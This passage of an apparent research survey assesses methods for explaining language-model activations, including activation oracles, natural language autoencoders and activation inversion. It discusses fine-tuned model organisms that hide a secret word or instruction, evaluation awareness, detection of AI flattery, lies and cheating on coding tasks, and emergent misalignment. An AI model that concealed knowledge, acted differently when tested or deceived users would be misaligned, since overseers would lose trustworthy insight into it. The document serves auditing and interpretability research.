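The full mixture did best overall. It adds 600,000 context-prediction examples to the labelled-only set, so the two differ only in the unlabelled text and the length of the training run. Comparing the smaller mixed set with the full one is less informative, because the full one has 2.5 times as much of every kind of data.

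These results cover only two amounts of unlabelled text, zero and 600,000 examples, on one model, so they don't establish a scaling law. A scaling law would have to predict the score for an untried amount of data, and finding one takes a series of runs in which only the amount of unlabelled text grows. Two points can't show whether the score was still rising at 600,000 or had levelled off at 100,000.

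### AObench

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Jan Bauer, Celeste De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead kept the amount of training fixed and varied the training data. They tested the oracles on AObench, a benchmark of 11 evaluations they built because existing tests were too easy to pass by recovering the input text.

Many of the evaluations concern a model that is partway through its reasoning. The oracle has to predict which answer the target would give to a question from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, if it were interrupted and made to answer immediately. It also has to judge whether the target is about to abandon its current approach, is flattering a user in a moral dispute, or has failed to notice that a puzzle lacks information needed to solve it. Another task is to name the numbers in an arithmetic equation. Two more evaluations test whether the oracle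 can identify a Taboo model's secret word and give details of the system prompt in use.

The remaining four test the quality of the answers: whether a description is specific enough to be wrong, whether it contains invented details, whether it gets the subject completely wrong (an oracle might describe hen houses when the text is about ice cubes), and whether the answer changes when identical tokens come from different contexts.

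The overall score is adjusted for chance, so guessing scores zero. Some evaluations use a language model to grade open-ended answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that such judges are noisy. The same people designed the benchmark and the training recipe, so the recipe may do better partly because it targets what the benchmark measures. Bauer and colleagues describe AObench as a work in progress.

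### Text from the target model, and better questions

Bauer and colleagues trained each oracle on 50 million tokens. They started from the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, which scored 0.244. They then replaced the web text used for context prediction with on-policy text, meaning text that the target model generated itself, in this case its reasoning.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a March 2026 post by Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had already proposed training on reasoning traces so that the oracle would learn what the target model's own text is like. There is also good reason to expect such text to be easier to learn from. The target's activations are part of the computation that determines how its own reasoning continues, whereas the continuation of a web page depends on the writer's plans, and the activations contain only the target's guess about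 those.

The score rose to 0.274, which Bauer and colleagues acknowledge is a small gain for a change with such a good argument behind it. The new text was reasoning, much of it mathematical, and so are many of the situations in AObench, so reasoning traces from another model might have helped just as much. Training on those would show whether it matters who wrote the text. It is also unclear what the baseline was trained on. Bauer and colleagues describe the original recipe as using only FineWeb, although half of its context-prediction data came from chatbot conversations. If their baseline left out the conversations, they compared reasoning traces with a narrower set of text than the original oracles had.

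Changing the labelled questions helped more, and this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues suspected that the questions from Pan and colleagues, whose answers may not be in the activations, were making oracles vague. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write replacements by splitting a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and asking about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer by reading the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations, which were all the oracle received.

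These questions count as labelled data because another model writes them. But the answers come from what the target model went on to write, so the task is close to context prediction. The oracle has to get one fact about the next 25 tokens right, rather than reproduce them word for word, including words that any competent writer might have used. Claude has already discarded the facts that were obvious from the text. One could read the result as support for predicting future text, provided someone first selects the parts worth predicting.

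The full recipe reached 0.435. The gains from on-policy text and from better questions come to 0.030 and 0.066 when measured separately, which together make about half of the total improvement of 0.191. The rest comes from supplying more layers, from a stronger injection, and perhaps from the changes helping one another. The injection formula now adds the copied vector at twice its former strength:

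h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Doubling the strength changes the result in the earlier example, where h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), from (3, 9) to (3, 14). It hardly changed the overall score, but the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79 to 85 per cent. Answers also became more specific over the series of changes, from 0.076 to 0.205 on the chance-adjusted scale. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they describe the improvements in hallucination and vagueness as "modest but significant".

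### Reading several layers at once

The original oracles received activations from one layer at a time. Bauer and colleagues compared layers of Qwen3-8B and found that the score peaked at layer 22, about 62 per cent of the way through the model. It was 0.025 higher there than at layer 18, the halfway point. Supplying layers 21 to 25 together raised the score by about 0.05, with the largest improvement on tests that compare a fine-tuned model with the original. Training takes longer with five layers because each token needs five placeholders in the oracle's prompt. Bauer and colleagues suggest that most users can get most of the benefit from a single layer at around 65 per cent depth.

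Niclas Luick, a co-author, came up with the idea of supplying several layers and had tested it earlier on classification. On seven tasks absent from training, his three-layer oracles scored roughly 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the single-layer oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released. Six-layer oracles built on the smaller Qwen3-4B gained up to 11 points. The extra layers made almost no difference on the tasks used in training. This is unusual, since most changes to training help first with the tasks being trained.

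Some of Luick's oracles trained on only about 400,000 examples, less than half as many as the single-layer oracles they outperformed. Each example supplied activations from three or six layers at once, so the difference in training data is smaller than these counts imply. Still, the result suggests that the number of examples was not the main limit on the original oracles' performance on these tasks.

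Accuracy rose most for recognising the language of a text and for telling whether a sentence refers to one person or several, from about 60 per cent to between 80 and 90. Luick tentatively suggests that target models compute such basic properties in particular layers, possibly early ones, which a single-layer oracle may not receive. If so, the gains would come mostly from including the right layer rather than from combining information across layers. An oracle trained on early layers alone would settle the question, but he did not train one.

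### Narrow tasks and linear probes

Bauer and colleagues tested whether a little specialised training after context prediction produces an excellent reader for a particular property, as it should if context prediction builds a general ability to read activations. They used a published collection of difficult questions about models' reasoning, and their specialised oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them.

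A probe for an 8B model is a single vector of a few thousand weights, while the oracle has billions. The two may tie because the information lies along a direction that a probe can already find, leaving nothing more for the oracle to extract. In the forum version of the paper, Bauer and colleagues suggest that they had too little training data for these tasks, which is also plausible. More data would help if there were too few examples, but not if the probe had already reached the limit. Either way, the case for an oracle at present rests on the questions for which nobody has trained a probe, and on its ability to answer in sentences.

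Bauer and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a language model judge rewarded answers that were specific and not obviously wrong. This did not improve the oracles generally either, as some scores rose and others fell. They attribute the mixed results to the judge, which could not reliably tell good answers about activations from bad ones, even with explicit criteria.

### Context-prediction loss and evaluation scores

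Training an oracle on more text lowers its loss, and Bauer and colleagues write that context prediction shows "a very strong scaling law". But they warn that the oracle may be fitting surface statistics of the text, with no meaningful gain on evaluations. This is practical advice from people who trained many oracles, and they do not support it with a plot of loss against evaluation scores.

There is a theoretical reason to take the warning seriously. Let X be the text up to the point where someone takes the activation, A the activation, and Y the text that follows. The target model computes A from X, so A can't contain information about Y that X lacks:

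I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An oracle that recovered all of X from the activation, and was good at continuing text, could in principle achieve the lowest possible loss without learning how the target model represents its conclusions. The inequality also holds for on-policy text, but there the target has already done much of the computation needed to predict Y. Reading the target's conclusions may therefore be an easier way to reach a low loss than recovering X and predicting Y from it.

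*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, trained on the original mixture with about a million examples. Three-quarters of that model's token-mixing layers do not use standard attention, and the loss stayed too high until the researchers extended the LoRA adapter to those layers. After this and one other change, the loss on data outside the training distribution was comparable to that of the Qwen3-8B oracle. So the mixture works on a newer and larger model, although a comparable loss is weak evidence that the two oracles explain activations equally well.

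Bauer and colleagues also noticed that most of the improvement on their evaluations came within the first 10 per cent of training, which they put at about 200,000 tokens. These figures are inconsistent, because 10 per cent of a 50-million-token run is 5 million tokens. Reading the figure as 200,000 examples doesn't resolve this, since at the original average of 65 tokens each they would total 13 million tokens, about a quarter of the run. The same number appears in the forum version, so it isn't a typing error in one document, but it may refer to a shorter pilot run. The percentage seems more reliable than the token count, though it is also an informal observation.

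The other 90 per cent of the data may still be useful. Suppose the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in data, starting at 50,000 tokens. Two of the three increases on the way to 50 million are complete by 5 million, so two-thirds of the gain would come in the first tenth of training. Going from 50 million to 500 million tokens would then add as much as going from 5 million to 50 million. But the results Bauer and colleagues saw would also fit a score that stopped rising at 5 million. They expect further training to improve their oracles, and note that theirs were trained on 50 million tokens, against 65 million for the originals.

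They tested one part of the comparison with language-model pretraining by changing the order of the data. In the first pass, 90 per cent of the examples were context prediction and 10 per cent were conversational questions, and in the second they reversed the proportions. This brought no meaningful improvement. When they trained on one task after another without mixing, the oracles forgot the earlier tasks. At this scale, at least, learning from raw text first and questions afterwards seems to have no advantage.

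A related method does have the kind of curve that is missing for context prediction. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the training questions after seeing how the model responded. The paper then measured how well the observer detected misbehaviour that did not appear in its training, such as flattery, lies and cheating on coding tasks. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a true case receives a higher score than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average rose smoothly as the training set grew, at first roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Variety helped here too, as an even mixture of questions about future behaviour and questions about hidden instructions reached 0.904, compared with 0.878 or 0.890 for one kind alone.

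The observer shares the target's weights and can read the whole conversation, so it is not an explainer in the sense used here, and its data are labelled. But the curve shows how performance on unfamiliar tasks changes with the amount of data, and the same measurement would be useful for unlabelled text. On the same evaluations, an activation oracle trained to predict behaviour and reconstruct input text averaged 0.796, while a more capable model that only read the transcript averaged 0.828.

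Bauer and colleagues still expect the largest improvements to come from a better unsupervised task. Their preferred candidate is the natural language autoencoder, and they doubt that predicting neighbouring tokens is the right task.

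## Do objectives that reconstruct activations scale?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the task Bauer and colleagues favour, train an explainer to describe an activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it from the description. This may scale better than training the explainer to predict text, because SAEs, which also reconstruct activations, kept improving with more text after concept decoders had levelled off. So far, more training has improved reconstructions. There is less evidence that it also improves explanations, and most of that evidence comes from one paper.

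### From an activation to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models and several open models. An NLA has two parts, each adapted from the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which one activation replaces a token's embedding, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor produces a vector from the explanation alone. It keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, which was two-thirds of the way through each of the three Claude models.

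Unmodified copies of the target model can't do this. The verbaliser has never received a vector from a late layer as input, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut passages off at random points, recorded the last token's activation, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each passage. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

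These summaries are rather speculative labels. Opus was instructed to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, so the first explanations reflect one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The format of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, stays the same through all later training.

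The second stage, reinforcement learning, needs no summaries. For each activation h, the verbaliser writes an explanation, the reconstructor turns it into a vector ĥ, and the verbaliser receives the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length one. An ordinary gradient cannot pass back through sampled words, so the verbaliser learns by trial and error. In the open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by regression. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start verbaliser helps keep the explanations readable. In early runs without a warm start, some explanations became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

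Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

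### What changes over training

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount, though this can't continue indefinitely because FVE cannot exceed 1. The training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Training the activation oracle for the much smaller Qwen3-8B took ten GPU-hours.

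To test whether the explanations also improve, the researchers used five evaluations in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), but some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 explainer's classification score rose from 83 to 86 per cent, so it apparently had nearly all of this ability before reinforcement learning began, and much of it may have come from the summaries written by Opus 4.5.

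The three runs differed in length and in compute per step, so the researchers plot these scores against FVE instead of data or compute. The curves therefore don't show how ten times as much text would change the scores. FVE also doesn't give a reliable ranking of explainers for different targets, since the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five evaluations.

Explanations often make plainly false claims about the input text, and the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports that the rate rose on three open models, and nobody has yet explained the difference. Writing quality fell steadily, which is unsurprising because the reward doesn't depend on it.

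The false claims are usually related to the passage's topic. The Opus 4.6 NLA's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading NLA explanations for themes and repeated claims.

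Two models trained together might develop a private code, which would raise the FVE without making the English any more meaningful. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. The verbaliser therefore seems to convey information mostly through the ordinary meaning of its words.

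### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows that the explanation contained enough information to recover the activation, but not that it correctly states what the activation represents or what it does in the target model. A false description can still identify the right thing, as when everyone at a party knows who "the man drinking champagne" is even though his glass contains cider.

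Šekrst and Geld contrast NLAs, in which the model that checks the explanation is trained alongside the model that writes it, with interpretability work in which the test is separate from the explanation. Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 suggested that the model found the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this intervention would probably have exposed it. Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual and establishes only that good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Experiments are needed to measure how often NLA descriptions are false.

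Identification works well. Chalnev, who independently developed nearly the same method, reportedly retrieved the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although linear probes were better at classification. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested both identification and the truth of the explanations on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

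Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a judge. It turns a candidate explanation c into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the real activation h:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

where AR is the reconstructor. In the first test, the candidates were the verbaliser's own explanation and explanations of activations from eight other conversations. Over 40 conversations the right explanation won all 320 comparisons. In the second test, the rivals were copies of the right explanation in which another model had falsified a single claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original now won only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The 95 per cent interval ran from 47 to 73 per cent, so the result is compatible with chance.

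One possible reason is that a wrong detail barely changes the reconstruction error, so the verbaliser gains almost no reward for getting that detail right. The angle between the reconstruction and the real activation is already about 22 degrees. Falsifying one claim increases it by 0.06 degrees on average, while swapping in an explanation from another conversation increases it by 23.86 degrees, about 400 times as much. Even a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true increases it by 1.78 degrees. Such a weak reward for accuracy would fit the flat rate of false claims in the Claude models, though Denamganaï did not test those models.

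The experiment is limited to one checkpoint, and only 35 conversations had usable rivals with a single false claim. Denamganaï also has to assume that the verbaliser's original explanation is true, because nobody can look up the correct description of an activation. NLA explanations contain many false claims, so some of the edits may have replaced one falsehood with another, and in those cases a lack of preference for the original would not be a failure of the reconstructor. All the claims concerned the text of the conversation, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was planning or believed, which matter most to an auditor. Every rival was an edited explanation, so the experiment also provides little evidence about errors the verbaliser makes unprompted.

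To explain the result, Denamganaï offers a general conjecture that training on reconstruction rewards descriptions for distinguishing one activation from another, not for being true. Denamganaï proves none of the conjecture's several versions and concedes that the strongest, on which nearly all optimal NLAs would fail to tell true from false, is probably wrong. This is because, for some kinds of data, the most accurate description would also be the easiest one to rebuild the activation from.

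A second conjecture is that the reconstructor gives an explanation about the same score however it is phrased. If so, unfamiliar phrasing can't explain why a false claim makes little difference to the score. The evidence for the conjecture is fairly good. A typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent of the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's explanation, though one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than a quarter of that distance.

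### The original authors' checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their objective does not require true explanations, and they tested for truth in other ways. Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was noisy for any single explanation. This looks more favourable than Denamganaï's result, but deleting a whole claim is a larger change than altering one word of it, and the target model was far more capable.

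They also edited explanations to test whether the target model's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA explanation at the line break described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

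The vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse", since the edited text contained it. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, a system prompt implied that even numbers would be rewarded, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting vector produced many more odd answers than adding a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

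Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal link, but they object to calling the state a belief, because a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs would respond in the same way. They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. Mentions of being tested were more common in NLA explanations of Opus 4.6 on safety evaluations than on ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. A state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would show the same pattern.

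The checks are good evidence that NLA explanations are not arbitrary labels, though they support broad themes, such as a planned rhyme or a suspicion of being tested, better than details. The edits and the awareness tests used trained NLAs and did not compare early and late stages of training, so they can't show that explanations become more accurate as training continues.

### A scaling law for activations, without words

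A different self-supervised objective has produced a proper scaling law. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce realistic activations. Training mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise ε in proportion t:

z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

The network receives the mixture and must predict the difference ε − z₀. If z₀ = (3, 1), ε = (−1, 1) and t = 0.5, the mixture is (1, 1) and the target is (−4, 0). To predict well, the network has to learn which activations are likely.

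Luo and colleagues trained networks with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on a billion activations from a small Llama model. The loss closely followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The constant 0.52 is the estimated floor, and the second term is the reducible part of the loss. Ten times as much compute multiplies that part by 10^(−0.169) ≈ 0.68, a cut of about 32 per cent. At 10^18 operations the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.395 and a total of 0.915. At 10^19 the figures are about 0.268 and 0.788, so the total falls by only 14 per cent. Halving the reducible part takes about 60 times the compute.

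Two practical measures improved along with the loss. The first concerns steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Large additions tend to make the output incoherent. Passing the altered activation through the diffusion network makes that activation more natural again, and networks trained with more compute gave a better combination of positive sentiment and fluent text.

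The second measure was how well a single internal unit of the network predicted the answer to a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. Averaged over 113 such tasks, the best units reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for individual neurons of the Llama model and 0.70 for an SAE. In a separate series of runs, this score rose with compute without levelling off.

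The probing trend may slightly overstate the benefit of larger networks. Luo and colleagues picked one candidate unit from each layer and kept the best, so the largest network, with 24 layers, had more candidates than the smallest, with 3. They also show the trend at the noise level where it was cleanest. Returns were already shrinking on another measure, the distance between generated and real activations, which fell from 0.68 to 0.61, 0.55 and 0.53 as the networks grew. The last doubling in size reduced this distance by just 0.02, although sampling error alone accounts for only 0.22 of it.

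The law is stated in terms of compute, which combines network size with the number of activations, and every network made a single pass over the same billion activations, so it doesn't isolate the value of more data. It also doesn't cover explanations in words. A person or another model still has to work out what a useful unit responds to, and that description still has to be checked.

### Writing text that evokes a direction

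Activation inversion, the method of De Schamphelaere and colleagues, produces passages that evoke a direction rather than describe it. If the passages are all about grocery shops, a person can infer what the direction stands for. The target model itself scores the passages, so there is no trained reconstructor that could share flaws with the passage generator.

Training again had two stages. The first used 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half were activations from web pages paired with the text that led up to them, and half were SAE directions paired with passages that activate them strongly. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with 300 updates of 2,048 directions each and eight attempted passages per direction. The researchers trained only one version, on Qwen3.6-27B, and did not compare the two stages at equal compute.

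The scaling curves in their main evaluation therefore show the effect of more searching rather than more training. A single written passage reached an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with activations the model had not seen in training. The best of 8 passages reached 0.82, and the best of 64 reached 0.85. Searching 10 million tokens of web text for the best match gave 0.57, and each doubling of the corpus added 0.025. If that trend held, matching a single written passage would take nearly 2 billion tokens, or between seven and eight more doublings.

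The same model, whose inversion training used only English web text and directions from an English SAE, was also tested on 21 other natural languages, programming languages and sources of mathematics. In 12 of them it beat a search through 10 million tokens from the same domain. This is a demanding comparison, since for French activations the search could draw on French text. The underlying Qwen model could already handle these kinds of text, so the result shows that the skill of inversion transfers, not that the model learnt new languages from English.

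De Schamphelaere and colleagues took 512 directions from an SAE that was not used in training and checked whether any of eight passages activated each one. For about 11 per cent of the directions, none did, and for 6.5 per cent, none of 64 passages did. Rare directions and those that track position or layout failed most often. Among directions related to lists and tables, 29 per cent failed, compared with 0.1 per cent of those related to topics. If a direction is active on the third item of a list, for example, it may not be possible to infer the context it needs from the direction alone.

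De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that such directions are hard for every explainer that reads one direction at a time, including NLAs and activation oracles, but nobody has tested this. They report that a language model could activate these directions after seeing examples from a corpus, so suitable texts exist but are hard to find from the direction alone.

The passages are also too alike. Training rewards only the single best match, so it doesn't encourage the model to produce the full range of texts that activate a direction. Descriptions that another language model wrote based on these passages covered 38 per cent of the new texts that activated the direction, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on passages from a corpus search.

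### Does a better fit bring better explanations?

A comparison between two methods suggests that the one that matches activations more closely can be worse at explaining them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared their inversion model with an NLA for the same Qwen model. On held-out activations, the best of two NLA explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.61, against 0.82 for the best of eight inversion passages, which took about the same number of tokens. But the NLA was better at naming unstated ideas that the target model needed to answer a prompt. For example, to answer which state flag shows the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair", the model has to infer "bear". On 92 prompts of this kind, the NLA named the missing idea 82 per cent of the time and the inversion model 50 per cent. The gap may overstate the NLA's advantage, because its outputs were about four times as long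 and so had more chances to include the idea.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether longer NLA training builds a general ability to read activations. They fine-tuned each of four verbaliser checkpoints from the Opus 4.6 run on Pan and colleagues' question-answer dataset. All four beat a model with no earlier training on activations. But later checkpoints were not reliably better than earlier ones, and the one taken straight after the warm start sometimes beat those trained with reinforcement learning.

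For comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to reproduce the text before an activation, using from 16,000 to 3 million sequences, and then fine-tuned them on the same questions. The studies of activation oracles include no such series of data sizes. The models were often as good as those that began as NLAs, and took less compute to train. But more text did not always help. In an evaluation about hints hidden in the prompt, the models trained on 2 and 3 million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning, which used one narrow dataset and did not override the earlier training. They are cautious about the comparison because rewording a question could shift scores by 10 per cent in either direction.

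The NLA is the only method so far whose explanations in words have been shown to become more informative as self-supervised training continues. This happened on three models, but some of the gains were modest, and the explanations did not become more accurate about details. Luo and colleagues have the stronger scaling result, but it concerns the usefulness of a network that explains nothing by itself. For activation inversion, the published results show a good fit at one level of training but do not show how explanation quality changes with more. Data and compute grew together in the NLA runs, so the contribution of data is unknown. Separating them would require training several NLAs on different numbers of activations with the same compute, then counting how many of their claims are true for each amount of data.

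## Can explainers read fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on?

In most of the results so far, the explainer reads the same model that supplied its training activations. An auditor will often have a fine-tuned version instead, since fine-tuning is a common source of hidden behaviours. Training a new explainer for each version would be expensive, so it matters whether the original explainer still works.

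Reading a fine-tuned model is a demanding test for two reasons. First, the explainer was not trained on any of that model's activations, and they may differ from everything in its training data. Second, the fact planted by fine-tuning is absent from the prompt, so recovering the prompt word for word would not reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned invented personal details into some target models. Such facts exist only in the altered weights, which the explainer cannot inspect, so it succeeds only if the facts affect the activations in a way it can detect.

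Explainers can read fine-tuned models in these tests because the fine-tuning is mostly light. It typically trains a small LoRA adapter, so a direction that represented "moon" in the original model probably still does afterwards. Explainers have recovered secrets planted by fine-tuning, but these test models may be easier to read than a model suspected of hiding something in practice.

### Models that keep secrets

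Researchers run these tests on model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known trait so that researchers can check a method's answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds that each act on a secret without revealing it.

The Taboo models, based on Gemma-2-9B, have to infer their secret word from example hints because it never appears in the training data. The gender models, also based on Gemma-2-9B, were trained on 500 questions whose answers all suit a man or all suit a woman, and they deny knowing the user's gender. The third kind, based on Llama-3.3-70B, receives an ordinary question along with an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64 (a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits). The model follows the instruction but refuses to decode it for the user.

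Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on all three, with 20 Taboo models. They took activations from prompts that asked each model for its secret, then asked the oracle a single question. The oracle named the Taboo word 21 per cent of the time. The best earlier interpretability method, based on the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into predictions of the next word, named it 4 per cent of the time. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. It identified the user's gender 97 per cent of the time, which also beat the earlier methods, though guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

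Black-box methods, which use only the text that goes in and out of a model, are strong competitors. The most effective one writes the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. Cywiński and colleagues found that this method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on gender and on the encoded instruction. It did poorly on Taboo because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret word in English, though asking for the word in another language helped. The oracle therefore has a clear advantage only on Taboo, and on the encoded instruction it does much worse than this quick black-box method.

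The comparison with earlier interpretability methods may also favour the oracle. Cywiński and colleagues had an auditing model with 4 or 8 billion parameters guess the secret from those methods' output. They chose a small model to imitate a weak auditor examining a stronger model. The oracle has 9 or 70 billion parameters and answers directly, so part of its lead could come from being better at guessing. The Taboo scores may not cover the same words, since Cywiński and colleagues report results for only three.

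However, 21 per cent may understate how well the oracle reads activations, because many of them may not have contained the word. A model can refuse to reveal a word without using it internally, as Cywiński and colleagues point out to explain the weak results of their own interpretability methods.

The encoded instruction is less fully absent from the prompt than the other two, because it appears there in Base64. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that cannot decode Base64, so that it could not get the answer by decoding the prompt. The oracle, however, is a copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which has some ability to decode Base64 even before fine-tuning. It might recover the encoded string from the activations and decode it, or the target model might already have decoded it. When Cywiński and colleagues applied their tools to the original model's activations, the tools helped the auditor only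 on this task. Giving the oracle activations from the original Llama on the same prompts would show how much of the 59 per cent depends on fine-tuning.

Varied training data also made results in these tests less sensitive to the learning rate. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts got 91 per cent on gender at its best learning rate but 65 per cent at the second best. Training on the full mixture, most of which is context prediction, gave stable results across nearly all the learning rates that Karvonen and colleagues tried. This matters in a real audit, where nobody has the answers needed to pick the best learning rate.

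### Subtracting the original model

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its activations from the fine-tuned model's and have the explainer read the resulting difference vectors. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with a testing procedure from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025).

The six target models were versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice (risky investments, dangerous sports or unsound medicine). The prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received the activation differences at the first ten tokens and had to describe what was happening in the text. An agent built on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers and guessed the topic of the fine-tuning, and a second model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

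The oracle averaged about 2, the grade for identifying the subject of the advice. Minder and colleagues' method, designed for such differences, did equally well but needed about 100 trial runs for tuning, while the oracle needed none. Both scored slightly higher than an agent that could only talk to the models.

Karvonen and colleagues treat a score of 2 as the effective maximum because higher scores are for identifying that the model is misaligned or that something is wrong with its advice, and most of the models showed little general misalignment. Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice sometimes makes a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Only one of the six models showed it to any significant degree, giving misaligned answers to 18 per cent of a set of unrelated questions.

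A better explainer might have scored above that ceiling, because the models still gave bad advice on their own subject and the rubric awards a 3 for naming the subject and hinting that something is wrong with it. But with so little room for higher scores, the test is weak evidence about which method reads the models better.

### The imprint of narrow fine-tuning

A second worry is that these models may be unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues compared 33 model organisms with their original models on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

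δ̄ = average of (h_ft − h_orig)

where h_ft and h_orig are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. They then converted δ̄ into words with Patchscopes and the logit lens, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. One model had learnt false facts about baking cakes. With δ̄ added, it answered the request for a joke with text about cake-baking methods.

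An agent that had these readings and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that had 50 prompts but no readings.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activation to the original value along the direction δ̄ and left the rest alone:

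h′ = P · h_orig + (I − P) · h_ft

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. If δ̄ points along the first axis, h_orig = (2, 1) and h_ft = (5, 3), then h′ = (2, 3). After this change, all three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. We would expect this from overfitting. The third model's result on web text was unclear, because replacing its activations along any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

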